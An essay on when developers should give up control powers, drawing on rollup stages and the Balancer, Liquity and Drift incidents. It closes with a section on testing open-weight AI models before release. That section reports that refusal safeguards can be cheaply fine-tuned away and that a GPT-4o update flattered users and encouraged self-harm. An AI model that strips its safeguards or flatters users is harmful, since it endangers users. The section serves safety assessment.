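For each power it plans to give up, the team should record the failure that the power protects against, the evidence that this failure is now rare, the date of that evidence, and the version of the code it applies to. If the evidence is weak, the contract needs a built-in limit on the damage the failure could cause. Without strong evidence or such a limit, the team should keep the power or narrow it.

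| Power given up | Failure it covered | Evidence that the failure is rare | Limit on the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrading code | A flaw in the contract | No serious findings in the latest reviews of the final code; proofs of its main rules; repeated scans with current AI tools | A cap on total deposits |
| Pausing | A theft in progress | The same evidence for every function that pays money out | Separate pools, so that a thief can't empty them all through one |
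| Changing fees, limits or rates | Settings that no longer suit the market | Simulations of past crashes and worse ones; a long period without manual changes | A formula with fixed upper and lower bounds |
| Choosing a price feed | A feed that stops or reports a false price | Tests with each feed stopped, delayed or wrong | A backup feed; withdrawals that need no price where possible |
| Removing assets | The collapse of an accepted asset | Tests in which each asset falls to zero | A separate market for each set of assets, with its own cap |
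| Creating tokens | Running out of tokens for promised rewards | Proof that the fixed supply covers every promise | Rewards that stop when the supply runs out, without blocking withdrawals |
| Granting roles | Key holders who lose their keys or leave | A rehearsal with several holders missing | No essential task that depends on a role |

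## Giving up control in stages: rollup councils and expiring pause powers

Developers can hand over control across several years, giving up one power at a time as they learn more about the system. Each step needs a trigger, which can be a condition, so that the power ends once the system meets published requirements, or a date, when the power ends whatever anyone has learned by then. The standard grades for rollups are based on conditions. The exchange Balancer used dates, and in November 2025 thieves stole more than $100 million from it, mainly from pools that nobody could pause any more.

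### By condition: L2BEAT's three stages

L2BEAT has graded rollups since June 2023, using an idea Buterin proposed in November 2022. Broadly, a few people control a Stage 0 rollup, code controls a Stage 2 rollup, and Stage 1 is somewhere in between.

Even at Stage 0, a rollup must publish its results on Ethereum, along with enough data for outsiders to reconstruct every account, and it must have a proper proof system. Some rollups attach a mathematical proof to each result. Others, called optimistic rollups, publish results that stand unless someone proves them wrong, usually within about a week. The later stages limit who can interfere with these results and how quickly.

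| Stage | Who can challenge a false result on an optimistic rollup | What the security council can do | Notice before an upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least five outsiders | No limit | None required |
| 1 | Anyone, or a fixed list that includes the council's members | Override the proof system if at least 75% of members agree | 7 days, unless the council makes the upgrade |
| 2 | Anyone | Act only on errors that the blockchain itself can detect | 30 days, except for repairs to those errors |

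From Stage 1 onward, a council needs at least eight members from a range of organisations, and the public must know their names or pseudonyms. If one organisation holds several keys, L2BEAT counts them as one member. A council of eight needs six signatures to override the proofs, as in Buterin's model.

Under the exception for council upgrades, six of eight members can replace a Stage 1 rollup's contracts immediately, without giving users a chance to leave first. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) examined L2BEAT's July 2025 data on 129 rollups and similar systems. In 111 of them, or 86%, someone could change the contracts without giving users time to withdraw.

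Ishmaev and colleagues also collected 32 public incidents from June 2022 to August 2025. Nineteen were failures of the sequencer, the operator that orders transactions, and few involved hostile or careless upgrades. The researchers still treat the missing exit windows as a high priority, because the danger stays invisible until someone misuses the upgrade power. The record suggests that councils have mostly behaved well so far, but it covers only three years and the incidents that became public.

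### When a few guardians do nothing

L2BEAT tightened Stage 1 in 2025 after finding that some rollups met its wording but not its purpose. L2BEAT's *Stages update* gives OP Mainnet, a large optimistic rollup, as an example. Any ten of its 13 council members could reverse a false result. Separately, the OP Foundation could switch off public challenges in an emergency, after which only the Foundation could publish results or dispute them.

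A corrupt Foundation could have switched off the challenges, bribed four council members to do nothing, and published a false result that gave it all the deposits. The other nine members would have been one short of the ten signatures needed to reverse the result, which would have become final after a week. Raising the council's threshold would have made this attack easier. If all 13 members had to sign, the Foundation would have needed to bribe only one.

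Buterin assumes that each member independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt. On that assumption, the chance that a council of 13 has at least ten corrupt members is about one in 47 million, and the chance that it has at least four is 3.4%.

Under the revised rule, bugs aside, stealing deposits or blocking withdrawals indefinitely should require compromising at least 75% of the council. People outside the council may still pause a rollup in an emergency, but the pause must expire automatically, and they must then wait before pausing again. L2BEAT gave projects six months to comply.

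Any team planning a staged handover can run the same check by asking, for each remaining power, what happens if the people meant to correct its misuse fail to act.

The Foundation's switch also had a legitimate use. OP Mainnet opened challenges to the public on 10 June 2024, and on 16 August the Foundation switched them off because of bugs in the proof system. If the switch had expired after two months, the Foundation would have lost it six days before needing it.

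### Slow progress to Stage 2

Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* lists eight rollups at Stage 1 in 2025: Arbitrum One, Starknet, and six that had recently moved up (Base, Optimism, Unichain, Scroll, Ink and Kinto). BlockEden.xyz's *Only 2 Out of 50+ L2s Hit Stage 2 Decentralization* reports that only two of more than 50 major rollups had reached Stage 2 by early 2026. MEXC names two Stage 2 systems, Facet v1 and Zk.Money (an old privacy service from the developer Aztec). The Defiant's *Aztec Reaches L2Beat Stage 2 After Governance Revokes Rollup Contract Ownership* reports that Aztec's newer network has also reached Stage 2, after a governance vote revoked ownership of its rollup contract.

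Almost none of the value in rollups is at Stage 2. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum fees are plummeting so fast* used L2BEAT's figures from early 2026 to put about 91.5% of it at Stage 1, 8.5% at Stage 0 and 0.01% at Stage 2. It also lists ten large rollups, six at Stage 1 and four at Stage 0, all of which someone could still upgrade.

Buterin wrote on 3 February 2026 that progress to Stage 2 had been "far slower and more difficult than originally expected" (quoted in Kim 2026, *ACD After Hours*). Some teams have said they may never go past Stage 1, citing doubts about the safety of their proof systems and regulations that require them to keep ultimate control.

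The first of these reasons can be a good one. In Buterin's model, a council should give up its override only when the proof system is extremely unlikely to fail, so a team that keeps its rollup at Stage 1 for years may be right to do so. But a council that just enjoys its power could give the same reason. Outsiders can more easily tell caution from attachment to power if the team has published what evidence would persuade it to move past Stage 1 and when it expects to have that evidence.

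### What the stages don't measure

The stages measure decentralisation, not security, so even Stage 2 sets no standard for how reliable a rollup's proof system has to be. L2BEAT says moving up a stage signals safety only if a team does so once the rollup's operators pose a greater risk than its bugs. A team that moves up to attract users may make its rollup more dangerous.

A rollup's stage is also a poor guide to its age or track record. Unichain was at Stage 1 in early 2026, but in May that year growthepie's *Ethereum L2 maturity stages*, which also accounts for a chain's age and readiness, still put it in the "early phase" group. A higher stage doesn't always mean more notice of upgrades, either. In CryptoSlate's list, Lighter, a Stage 0 rollup, has a 21-day delay on ordinary upgrades, though an emergency can reduce it to zero. Base, at Stage 1, has no delay.

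The grades also don't account for companies that control a rollup's tokens. dYdX v3, a trading system, was at Stage 1 because its operators couldn't block withdrawals. But the only token it supported was USDC, whose issuer, Circle, could have blocked withdrawals for everyone.

### By calendar: Balancer's pause windows

Balancer's users deposit tokens in pools, and traders swap one token for another against those deposits. For each version of a pool, Balancer launches a factory, a contract that creates new pools on request. Traditionally, Balancer could pause pools only during the six months after their factory launched, so nobody could ever pause a pool created later.

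A fixed date lets users see in the code exactly when the power will end, and the developer can't find an excuse to extend it. After that date, nobody gains anything by threatening the people who used to hold the power.

Balancer lengthened its pause window after a hack in 2023. In April 2024 a governance proposal, BIP-585, argued that Balancer could have prevented all the losses if it had been able to pause every affected pool. The factory for the current design, version 5 of the Composable Stable Pools, dated from July 2023, and its pause window had already closed. The proposal introduced version 6, with a four-year window lasting until early 2028. A pool paused at the very end of that window would resume trading automatically six months later, and nobody could pause it after that.

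BIP-585 acknowledged the main risk of a longer window. Someone might coerce the people in charge into pausing the pools and then removing everyone else's right to restart them, which could stop trading for a long time. But users could still withdraw their money from a paused pool.

The new pause window didn't apply to the old pools. BIP-585 called for switching off the v5 factory in mid-2024, but this only prevented people from creating more v5 pools. Nobody could pause the existing ones, which kept running, and many users left their money in them.

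Curve, another exchange, chose a much shorter window. The code of its main pool for dollar tokens lets the owner stop trading only in the first two months, and users can still withdraw their share of each token while trading is stopped. In July 2023, thieves robbed several Curve pools by exploiting a bug in the compiler, the program that had translated the pools' source code. The bug had gone unnoticed for about two years, far longer than the two-month window, though it is unclear whether a longer window would have saved any of the pools.

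### A known problem of unknown severity

Thieves exploited a Balancer function that always rounded down when converting token amounts to a common scale. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, give an example from the attack in which a trader takes out 17 of a token's smallest units at a conversion rate of about 1.058. The result should have been almost 18, but the code recorded 17, so it understated the amount taken by about 5.5% and charged the trader too little.

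In a normal trade, involving trillions of such units, the error is negligible. The attacker made it matter in three steps:

1. Balancer lets users make many trades in one transaction and settle their debts at the end. The attacker used this to borrow shares in a pool and swap them for almost all its tokens, leaving only tiny balances.
2. The attacker then made dozens of tiny trades, each of which slightly lowered the pool's value in the contract's own calculations. The price of the pool's shares fell with it.
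3. Finally, the attacker bought back enough of the cheap shares to repay the debt and kept the remaining tokens.

Security firms had audited Balancer's contracts 11 times, according to Coinlive, but Brener and colleagues point out that the four firms had each reviewed different parts. OpenZeppelin's second audit ended on 10 September 2021, and ten days later Balancer added the pool type that thieves later robbed. According to a comment in the older code, the rounding was harmless only if later code left a certain function unchanged, but the new pools changed that function.

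The following month Trail of Bits found the rounding problem in a related type of pool. The firm's *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* says its reviewers gave the finding an "undetermined severity" because they couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it. They recommended thorough fuzz testing. The firm reviewed the Composable Stable Pools themselves in September 2022, but the agreed scope left out the math library those pools used.

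Formal verification missed the flaw too. In 2022 the security firm Certora had proved that nobody could create pool shares without adding assets. To make the proof manageable, it had simplified the pool's arithmetic, which hid the rounding errors. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) says that checking that swapping one token for another and back never produces a gain would have caught the problem.

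This history weakens any argument that 11 audits justified letting the pause expire, because only some of them covered the code that failed, and one had reported the problem without determining how serious it was. A team that is about to lose its last way to intervene should treat a finding of unknown severity as serious until someone shows otherwise.

### The attack of 3 November 2025

Combining Certora's timeline with the one in Rekt News' *Balancer* gives this sequence:

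| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:45 | The attacks begin |
| 07:46 | The monitoring firm Hypernative detects unusual trades |
| About 08:07 | Hypernative's automatic system has paused every v6 pool that Balancer could pause |
| About 08:15 | Certora notices the attack, and another security firm, PeckShield, posts a public warning |
| 08:39 | The first copycat attack |
| 10:30 | Certora identifies the rounding error |

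Nobody could pause Balancer's v5 pools. The v6 pools stopped trading more than two hours before anyone had worked out the cause, so an emergency pause is useful only if the people who control it are allowed to act on suspicion. They can reasonably do so when the pause does little harm. Users could still withdraw from the paused v6 pools, and two large depositors took out about $1.9 million, according to Crypto Radar News' *Balancer Identifies Root Cause of $116 Million Exploit* (2025), a retelling of Balancer's preliminary report.

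Estimates of the total loss range from just over $100 million to about $129 million, partly because some include other exchanges that had copied Balancer's code. CertiK puts the loss at about $113 million for Balancer and $16 million for two of the copies, Beets and BEX. Rekt News breaks the losses down by pool and blockchain, but not by pool version. ForkLog, citing a statement from Balancer, says that the v5 pools suffered most of the damage and the v6 pools "avoided extensive depletion".

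### Why this was not a clean experiment

The two versions had the same flaw and faced the same attacker on the same morning, but only one could be paused. That makes the case unusually informative, though it doesn't show how much money a working pause would have saved in the v5 pools.

The pause may have come too late to save much of the stolen money. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, say the theft took under 30 minutes, while Rekt News says it took just over an hour. If the money left at a steady rate, between a third and two-thirds was already gone when the pause came after 20 minutes. The true share may be higher, because about $91.5 million of the losses were on Ethereum, where Rekt News lists one main attack transaction, and a pause could not have helped a pool that was emptied in the first minute.

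The attacker also had reason to choose the pools with the most money. Two pools accounted for 72% of the losses on Ethereum. If the v6 pools held less, they would have lost less even without a pause. Balancer had also lengthened the pause window between the versions and prepared for an outside firm to trigger the pause automatically. If a v5 pause had depended on people waking up and signing, it might have taken much longer than 20 minutes.

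Some of the unpausable pools were also saved. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, describe how Balancer and Certora emptied vulnerable pools before any thief reached them.

The evidence for a pause is stronger for later attacks. Even a pause that is too slow to stop the first theft can protect whatever is left. The first attacker had published a helper contract that others could adapt by changing a few addresses, and copycats were still attacking copies of Balancer a week later. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) concludes that projects sharing code need to be able to pause quickly on every blockchain they use.

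### What should trigger each stage

A fixed date is a poor trigger for giving up pause powers because flaws can surface at any time. OP Mainnet needed its emergency switch after 67 days. Balancer's flaw entered the code of these pools on 20 September 2021. Even a four-year pause window starting that day would have been too short, closing six weeks before the theft. The v6 pools could still be paused because their factory was only 20 months old.

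The conditions for giving up control differ from step to step. The move from full council control to a limited override can come early, since it removes little that an honest council needs. The team first has to recruit enough independent members, make sure users can withdraw without the operators' help, and check that a few inactive members can't allow a theft. Outsiders can verify most of these conditions.

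Before a team gives up its last override or pause, it should have strong evidence about the code itself. After the Balancer exploit, that should include reviews of every library the code uses, with no findings left open, even those of unknown severity. The team should also record each time it uses the power. If it had to intervene because of a bug, or has since changed the code, the waiting period should restart. Under these rules, OP Mainnet's waiting period would have restarted in August 2024, and Balancer's v5 pools would have kept their pause at least until someone had determined whether the rounding was exploitable.

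Someone other than the team should judge whether it has met the conditions. Unlike a contract, an outside judge can also fix a gap in the conditions, as L2BEAT did. If OP Mainnet's code had automatically dropped the council's powers once the system met the original definition of Stage 1, the gap would have been permanent.

### Lapse by default or renewal

A power can end on a set date unless someone renews it, or continue until someone decides to end it. The better default depends on how much harm the power can do.

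Suppose a contract holds $100 million, has a 2% chance of a theft each year, and could save half the money by pausing. The power to pause is then worth about $1 million a year. If there is a 5% chance each year of a wrongful pause, and each one costs users 0.5% of their deposits in lost trading, the expected cost is $25,000 a year. The power should continue by default, provided each pause ends automatically and leaves withdrawals open. These limits also address most of the worry about coercion in BIP-585, since a coerced holder of the power could interrupt trading but not stop it for years.

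Suppose an unrestricted power to upgrade would save the same $1 million a year, but there is a 1% chance each year that a thief or a corrupt insider uses it to take all $100 million in the system. The expected loss is also $1 million a year, so users gain nothing on balance. The power's holders may still want to keep it, so it should lapse unless people who don't hold the key renew it.

When a power expires, a weaker one should replace it, such as the power to make upgrades after a 30-day delay. Developers should lose the last means of repair only through a deliberate decision based on current evidence, never because people forgot to vote or failed to reach a quorum.

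Users need enough notice to act before a pause power lapses. The contract can announce the expiry date well ahead, and renewal decisions should close early enough for anyone who dislikes the result to withdraw first. If the power expires for good, the contract can keep paying out old deposits but take new ones only from depositors who explicitly accept the risk. Balancer's v5 pools had no such restriction. Letting the pause power expire also didn't protect the company behind the pools. Within months of the attack, its co-founder decided to close Balancer Labs, citing "real and ongoing legal exposure" (Martinelli, *On the Future of Balancer*).

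## What happened when contracts could not be fixed, and when keys were kept

Balancer's older pools originally had an emergency pause but later lost it. The lending system Liquity V2 never had an administrator. Twenty days after its launch, its developers learned that it might have a serious flaw, which they couldn't repair. As far as they know, no user lost money. Much larger losses have come from powers to intervene that people kept, including about $280 million stolen from the trading system Drift in April 2026.

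### Liquity V2: a flaw in a permanent contract

Liquity's borrowers lock up ether, or tokens that represent staked ether, and receive BOLD, a token meant to be worth one dollar. At launch, a loan against ether needed collateral worth at least 110% of the debt. Holders can deposit BOLD in a Stability Pool, which earns 75% of the interest borrowers pay. In return, the pool pays off any loan whose collateral falls below the minimum, and depositors receive that collateral.

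ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Bold Smart Contracts* (2025) describes a system that has no administrators once its developers finish setting it up. Nobody can then upgrade it or add a new type of collateral. The code has a built-in emergency stop, which closes the market for one type of collateral if its price feed fails or if the total collateral falls too low. The stop responds only to these failures, which the developers foresaw, so an accounting error in the Stability Pool would not trigger it.

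The team had good evidence by the standards of the field. Cantina's *Liquity / liquity-bold* lists six reviews by five firms between August and December 2024, including formal verification by Certora. The reviews had caught serious problems. The worst one that ChainSecurity reported involved rounding. Borrowers could join a group that shared an interest rate, and the code recorded each member's part of the group's debt as shares, rounded down. An attacker could repeatedly inflate the debt per share, by at least half each time. After about 120 repetitions, a new loan of 2,000 BOLD would round down to zero shares, so the attacker would keep the BOLD and the rest of the group would owe it. Liquity fixed this by blocking new loans in any group where the debt per share had grown too large.

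Liquity V2 launched on 23 January 2025, according to The Block's *Liquity Stability Pool urges users to close positions* (2025). On 12 February someone told the team about a possible flaw in the Stability Pool. Liquity's *V2 Redeployment Updates* (2025) shows that the team asked depositors to leave the same day, confirmed the flaw the next day and said it would launch a corrected version. The team could protect depositors only by posting a public message, which thieves could also read, and depositors who missed it stayed exposed.

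By 18 February the advice covered almost everyone. Liquity told borrowers to close their loans while BOLD was still easy to buy, and told people who held BOLD without a loan to sell it. Borrowers need BOLD to repay, and the supply shrinks as loans close, so the last borrowers to repay may have to pay more than a dollar for each token. An orderly exit from a lending system can therefore cost users money even without an attack.

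### What the flaw was

Liquity's updates don't describe the flaw, but the March version shows which code the developers changed. Updating every deposit after each bad loan would be expensive, so the pool keeps a single number, P, and multiplies it each time by the fraction of the pool that remains. A user who deposited when P was 1 and returns when it is 0.6 has 60% of the deposit left, plus a share of the seized collateral. If a bad loan nearly empties the pool, P becomes tiny and rounding errors matter much more. The March version always keeps at least one BOLD in the pool, stores P with 18 more digits, and removes code meant to correct rounding errors.

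The developers already knew of one problem in this arithmetic, which Liquity's technical guide describes. The pool's record of the interest it owed could fall below the total due to depositors, particularly after a loan had left little in the pool. If everyone then tried to collect, the contract would eventually try to subtract more than it had recorded, and the claim would fail. The guide calls the root cause "not yet clear" but lists the rounding correction as the suspected cause.

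A trial patch removing this correction appears as number 261 in the project's public list of issues and changes. The patch dates from early October 2024 or earlier, because number 425, an issue that ChainSecurity cites, was already on the list by then. The correction was still in the code that launched in January. This may or may not be the flaw that Liquity confirmed in February, but it was an unexplained error in the part of the system that failed.

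### What the relaunch took

The developers had a fix by 21 February, nine days after the warning, and planned to relaunch in mid-March. They then decided that a permanent contract needed more scrutiny, so they held a public contest to find flaws from 21 March to 27 April. The code ran to 6,535 lines, and Cantina directed entrants to its complex parts, including the pool's arithmetic, and to a test version of the pool that they could call directly. More than 800 researchers took part and submitted 700 findings. Dedaub's *Liquity v2 ~ Cantina Fixes Review* (2025) reports that the contest identified no major issues. The corrected system went live on 19 May, 96 days after the first warning. In *Liquity V2 is LIVE* (2025), Lekhak again promised that nobody could alter its rules.

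The extra reviews were worthwhile, because the March version had introduced a new fault. The code was meant to multiply P by a billion whenever P fell below a certain value, but it also did so when P equalled that value. P could then exceed its intended maximum, and the code would miscalculate depositors' gains. ChainSecurity rated the fault as low severity, and Liquity corrected it before the relaunch. Compound's far more expensive bug in 2021 was also a single wrong comparison. If Liquity had held an upgrade key, it could have installed the March version, including the new fault, within days.

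The contest's prize pot was $350,000 if anyone found a critical flaw, $250,000 if the worst flaw was high severity, and $125,000 if it was medium. The contest found no major issues, so Liquity probably paid less than the full amount, though it also paid for further audits. The three months in which the team told its own users to stay away, plus what those users spent on leaving and coming back, were probably a greater loss than the prizes and audits.

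A power to pause the pool while leaving withdrawals open would have protected depositors who missed the warning. A power to upgrade might have spared everyone from having to move. There were no known losses for either power to reduce, but depositors could have lost money if a thief had found the flaw first.

### The same code with the keys kept

Other teams had licensed Liquity V2's code for their own lending systems, and some kept the powers that Liquity had given up. Dedaub's *Felix* (2024) describes one such system, which put every contract behind an upgradeable proxy and made some fixed settings adjustable. The Felix team gives two reasons to trust the code in *Navigating DeFi’s Dark Forest*: four security firms had reviewed it, and it relies heavily on the original system, Liquity V1. The team still added an emergency pause and a cap on borrowing.

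Felix planned to require five of nine signers for critical actions and three of nine for routine ones. If each signer independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt or compromised, as in Buterin's model of councils, there is about a 0.09% chance of at least five bad signers, but a 5.3% chance of at least three. The changes that three signers could make would therefore need strict limits.

The Mento project's version of the code has an upgradeable Stability Pool. ChainSecurity's *Mento Liquity v2* says this pool lets outside trading strategies use the deposits, so Mento may not have made it upgradeable in response to Liquity's flaw.

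The appeal to Liquity V1 is partly justified. V1 has run for years without a critical loss, as have the unchangeable core contracts of Uniswap v2 and v3. Felix notes that V1 has held hundreds of millions of dollars, and at one time more than a billion. But V2 added several types of collateral, interest rates that borrowers choose, and interest payments through the Stability Pool. It kept V1's method of tracking deposits but also used it for the new payments. V1's record is therefore much weaker evidence about V2, just as the record of Uniswap's earlier versions is much weaker evidence about v4.

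### Losses through powers that people kept

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $2.2 billion stolen from crypto platforms in 303 incidents in 2024, according to The Record's *Chainalysis*. Investment Executive's *Crypto crime up in 2024* reports that stolen private keys were involved in 43.8% of that year's theft by value. FullyCrypto puts the share for smart contract flaws at 8.5%. Those shares come to roughly $960 million through keys and $190 million through contract flaws.

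These figures don't show that giving up admin keys would have prevented $960 million of theft, because a private key can control an exchange's storage wallet or one person's savings instead of a contract. The owner of a wallet can't destroy its key without losing the money.

The later figures measure different things. Asia Times reports that Chainalysis attributed 88% of losses in the first three months of 2025 to stolen keys at centralized services such as exchanges. This does not show a rise from the earlier 43.8%, because it covers only one quarter, and one huge theft dominated it. Chainalysis later published a broader count for 2024, in which thefts from individuals came to $1.5 billion, or 44% of the total, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*. Those numbers imply a total of about $3.4 billion for 2024, well above the earlier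 $2.2 billion. The 44% for individuals is close to the 43.8% for keys only by coincidence.

Attackers robbed the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Gerut (2026), in *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*, puts the loss at $1.46 billion and says the attackers got in through a software developer's laptop at an outside platform that Bybit relied on. The FBI quickly blamed North Korea, according to Fortune (2025). The theft is a strong reason to protect keys better but a weak reason to give them up, since an exchange can't operate without them. It also shows that a list of key holders is incomplete unless it includes the companies whose software they use to sign.

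### Drift: a council that approved its own removal

Drift, a leveraged trading platform on the Solana blockchain, is a more useful case because the attackers stole control over a financial program. A five-member Security Council held Drift's administrative powers. Signed transactions on Solana normally expire within minutes, but the attackers exploited a feature called a durable nonce, which keeps a transaction valid until someone submits it.

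Drift traced the attacker's preparations to 23 March 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attacker misled council members about what they were signing and stored the approvals for later. ForkLog reports that at least two of the five signers approved. A few days later, Drift replaced some or all of the council in a scheduled rotation, but by 30 March the attacker was preparing again with the new council.

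On 1 April the attacker submitted the stored approvals and took over as administrator within minutes. The attacker used those powers to list a malicious asset and remove every limit on withdrawals. One analysis that The Hacker News cites found that the money was gone within ten seconds. Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reports that Drift put the loss at about $280 million, and Garcia (2026) reports that industry experts suspected North Korea of the attack.

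Four Pillars, a research firm, blamed the attack on the low number of signatures Drift required and the lack of any further safeguard. It found no bug in Drift's contracts and no leaked keys. If two signatures out of five are enough and each signer independently has a 10% chance of being deceived, an attacker has an 8.1% chance of getting enough signatures. That is about 30 times the chance of deceiving at least four members of a seven-member council at the same rate. The real chance is probably higher than 8.1%, because a trick that fools one signer is likely to fool the next.

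Four Pillars compares Drift with Resolv, a project that was exploited ten days earlier and had no multisig. Requiring more signatures would have helped both projects, but a delay might have helped Drift more. The theft took ten seconds, too fast for any human to stop, but if a change of administrator had taken a week to come into force, the council could have noticed the transfer and cancelled it. The same administrator also controlled Drift's withdrawal limits, so they gave no protection against someone who had taken over that role. A maximum fixed in the code would have restricted the thief as well.

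Keeping the power to intervene has also prevented losses, though those cases attract less attention. According to Catenaa, the lending system Venus avoided permanent losses from a September 2025 incident through quick detection and a governance decision. Zcash's developers repaired the counterfeiting flaw in 2026 because they could still change the code. Neither case required a few signers to have unrestricted, immediate control.

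### Which decisions were premature

The table applies the same questions to the cases where developers gave up a power. The last column is based on the evidence available at the time, not on the outcome.

| Case | Power given up | Evidence at the time | What went wrong | Loss | Would the power have helped? | Premature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancer's v5 pools | Pausing, by expiry | 11 audits with gaps in coverage; a rounding fault of undetermined severity | Thieves exploited a rounding error in November 2025 | Most of a total above $100 million | Yes, but a pause might have saved only part of the money | Yes |
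| Liquity V2, first launch | All administration | Six reviews; V1's record; an unexplained accounting error | A flaw in the Stability Pool, confirmed after three weeks | No known loss to users | Yes, by protecting depositors who missed the warning | Probably |
| Uniswap v4 core | Upgrading code | Nine audits, a large contest and an open bounty | Cork Protocol's own add-on lacked a check | $11 million, from Cork | Unlikely, since the fault was in Cork's code | No |
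| Aztec Connect | All administration | Unclear | A thief exploited the retired contract in June 2026 | About $2.1 million | Yes, if someone was still monitoring it | Unclear |

The verdict on Liquity is the easiest to dispute. Liquity's defenders can point out that it commissioned six reviews, more than most projects do, and that the reviewers had found and fixed a critical flaw. Nobody can show that a contest before January would have caught the flaw in the pool.

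However, the team had not understood the cause of an accounting error in that pool. Unless the developers had resolved it by other means before launch, they should have treated it as serious, for the same reason that Balancer should have pursued its rounding fault. Liquity could also have held a contest before launch, since it could afford one two months later. Someone found the flaw within three weeks of launch, which suggests that a few more weeks of public testing had a fair chance of finding it. This judgement holds even though no losses occurred.

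The relaunch in May is much easier to defend because the team had followed up the obvious gaps in its evidence. It had reworked the part that failed, put all the code through a contest, and had the later changes reviewed again. A flaw could still remain, and users would again have only a public warning to protect them.

Drift made the opposite mistake by keeping more power than it needed, in a form that was easy to steal. It had ample reason to restrict its council before April 2026, because Trail of Bits had recommended delays and separate roles in June 2025 and Bybit had already lost over a billion dollars. Drift could have restricted the council without giving up the ability to repair the code.

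### What the record leaves out

In 2024, about five times as much money was stolen through keys ($960 million) as through contract flaws ($190 million), but comparing the danger per dollar also requires knowing how much money was exposed to each. Keys were the greater danger per dollar only if the average amount that could have been taken with stolen keys was less than about five times the average amount in smart contracts. Nobody has reliable values for either amount, and much of the money belongs in both, because an upgradeable contract can be robbed through its code or its keys.

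The 8.5% attributed to contract flaws doesn't measure the losses caused by immutability either, because it counts bugs in upgradeable and unchangeable contracts together. The theft from Balancer would count as a contract flaw, although the lack of a pause affected how much the thieves could take. The Drift theft fits poorly in any category, since the signers kept their keys and themselves approved the transactions that caused the loss.

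One theft can also greatly change a year's total. The Bybit theft made up about 44% of the value stolen in 2025, and the three largest breaches made up 69% of all losses from services. If the attack on Bybit had failed, the year's total would have been about $1.9 billion instead of $3.4 billion, with no change in anyone else's security. A team's own risk therefore does not necessarily rise and fall with these totals.

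Near misses are harder to count than thefts, and they are more visible in unchangeable contracts. Liquity had to tell every user about its flaw because it had no other way to protect them. A team with an upgrade key can fix a similar flaw before announcing it, and may never announce it. Counting publicly known flaws therefore makes unchangeable contracts look worse. Counting only thefts would instead make a case like Liquity's look like a complete success.

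The long-lived systems are a biased sample too. People cite Liquity V1 and Uniswap because they survived and attracted large deposits. Users left many failed or suspect projects before they could build a track record, and most unchangeable contracts never held enough money to attract thieves. A developer who deletes a key today therefore can't assume that their system is as likely to survive as the best-known ones were.

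The projects that reused Liquity V2's code could eventually provide a fairer comparison, because it would start from a list of projects drawn up before anyone knew which would fail. Liquity expected more than 15 of them, on various blockchains, and knew that some would be upgradeable. Someone would have to record how much each project held over time, which powers its developers kept, every misuse of those powers, and every flaw, including those repaired before anyone lost money. The comparison would still be imperfect, since each team changed the code and the more cautious teams may have kept more control.

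## What to test before releasing model weights

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer has to judge the model by what strangers could turn it into, because anyone can retrain a copy. Published weights therefore lack the assurance of a smart contract that nobody can change, which keeps running the code its reviewers read. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model that passed its safety tests can have any number of modified versions that would have failed them, and nobody has to test those versions before people use them.

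### What release gives up

A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, ban users, fix every copy or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people later downloaded more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but couldn't have made anyone install it.

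Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is the one common safeguard that stays in the weights, and it is easy to undo. *MAIAM* reports that undoing it takes a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. Most people who want an unrestricted model don't need to do this themselves, because one skilled team can remove the refusals and upload the result for everyone. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of such models are already online. Users can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

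A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a release is safe. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski and colleagues compared models from two families, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards. The difference in dangerous capability between the two versions grew with model size, so testing only the intact version may miss more of the danger in a larger model.

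### The assessment in order

The developer should remove the refusals before comparing the model with its rivals. Otherwise the comparison may only show which model refuses more often.

| Step | What the developer does | What should delay or stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure dangerous capability | Tests the skills that most attackers lack | Scores close to a danger level set in advance |
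| 2. Fine-tune adversarially | Removes refusals, then trains the model for harmful tasks | Scores that reach the danger level, or are still climbing towards it when training stops |
| 3. Compare with what people already have | Runs the same tests on existing models, with the same tools and training | A clear advantage over anything people can already download |
| 4. Bring in outsiders | Gives them the weights, enough time and freedom to publish | A serious objection that nobody has answered |
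| 5. Judge the defences | Asks the people who would have to respond how long they need | Defences that will take longer to prepare than attackers need to use the model |

In adversarial fine-tuning, testers train the model further to see how dangerous it becomes without its safeguards. The result depends on how capable an attacker they imitate, so they should state the budget, skills and data they assume the attacker has. Testing what a hobbyist could do with one computer doesn't show what a well-funded laboratory could do.

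In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used general capability scores and put the leading open model 93 days behind on 3 December. Defenders who can use the best closed models have roughly that long to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. If hospitals take a year to install a security update, a few months' warning isn't enough.

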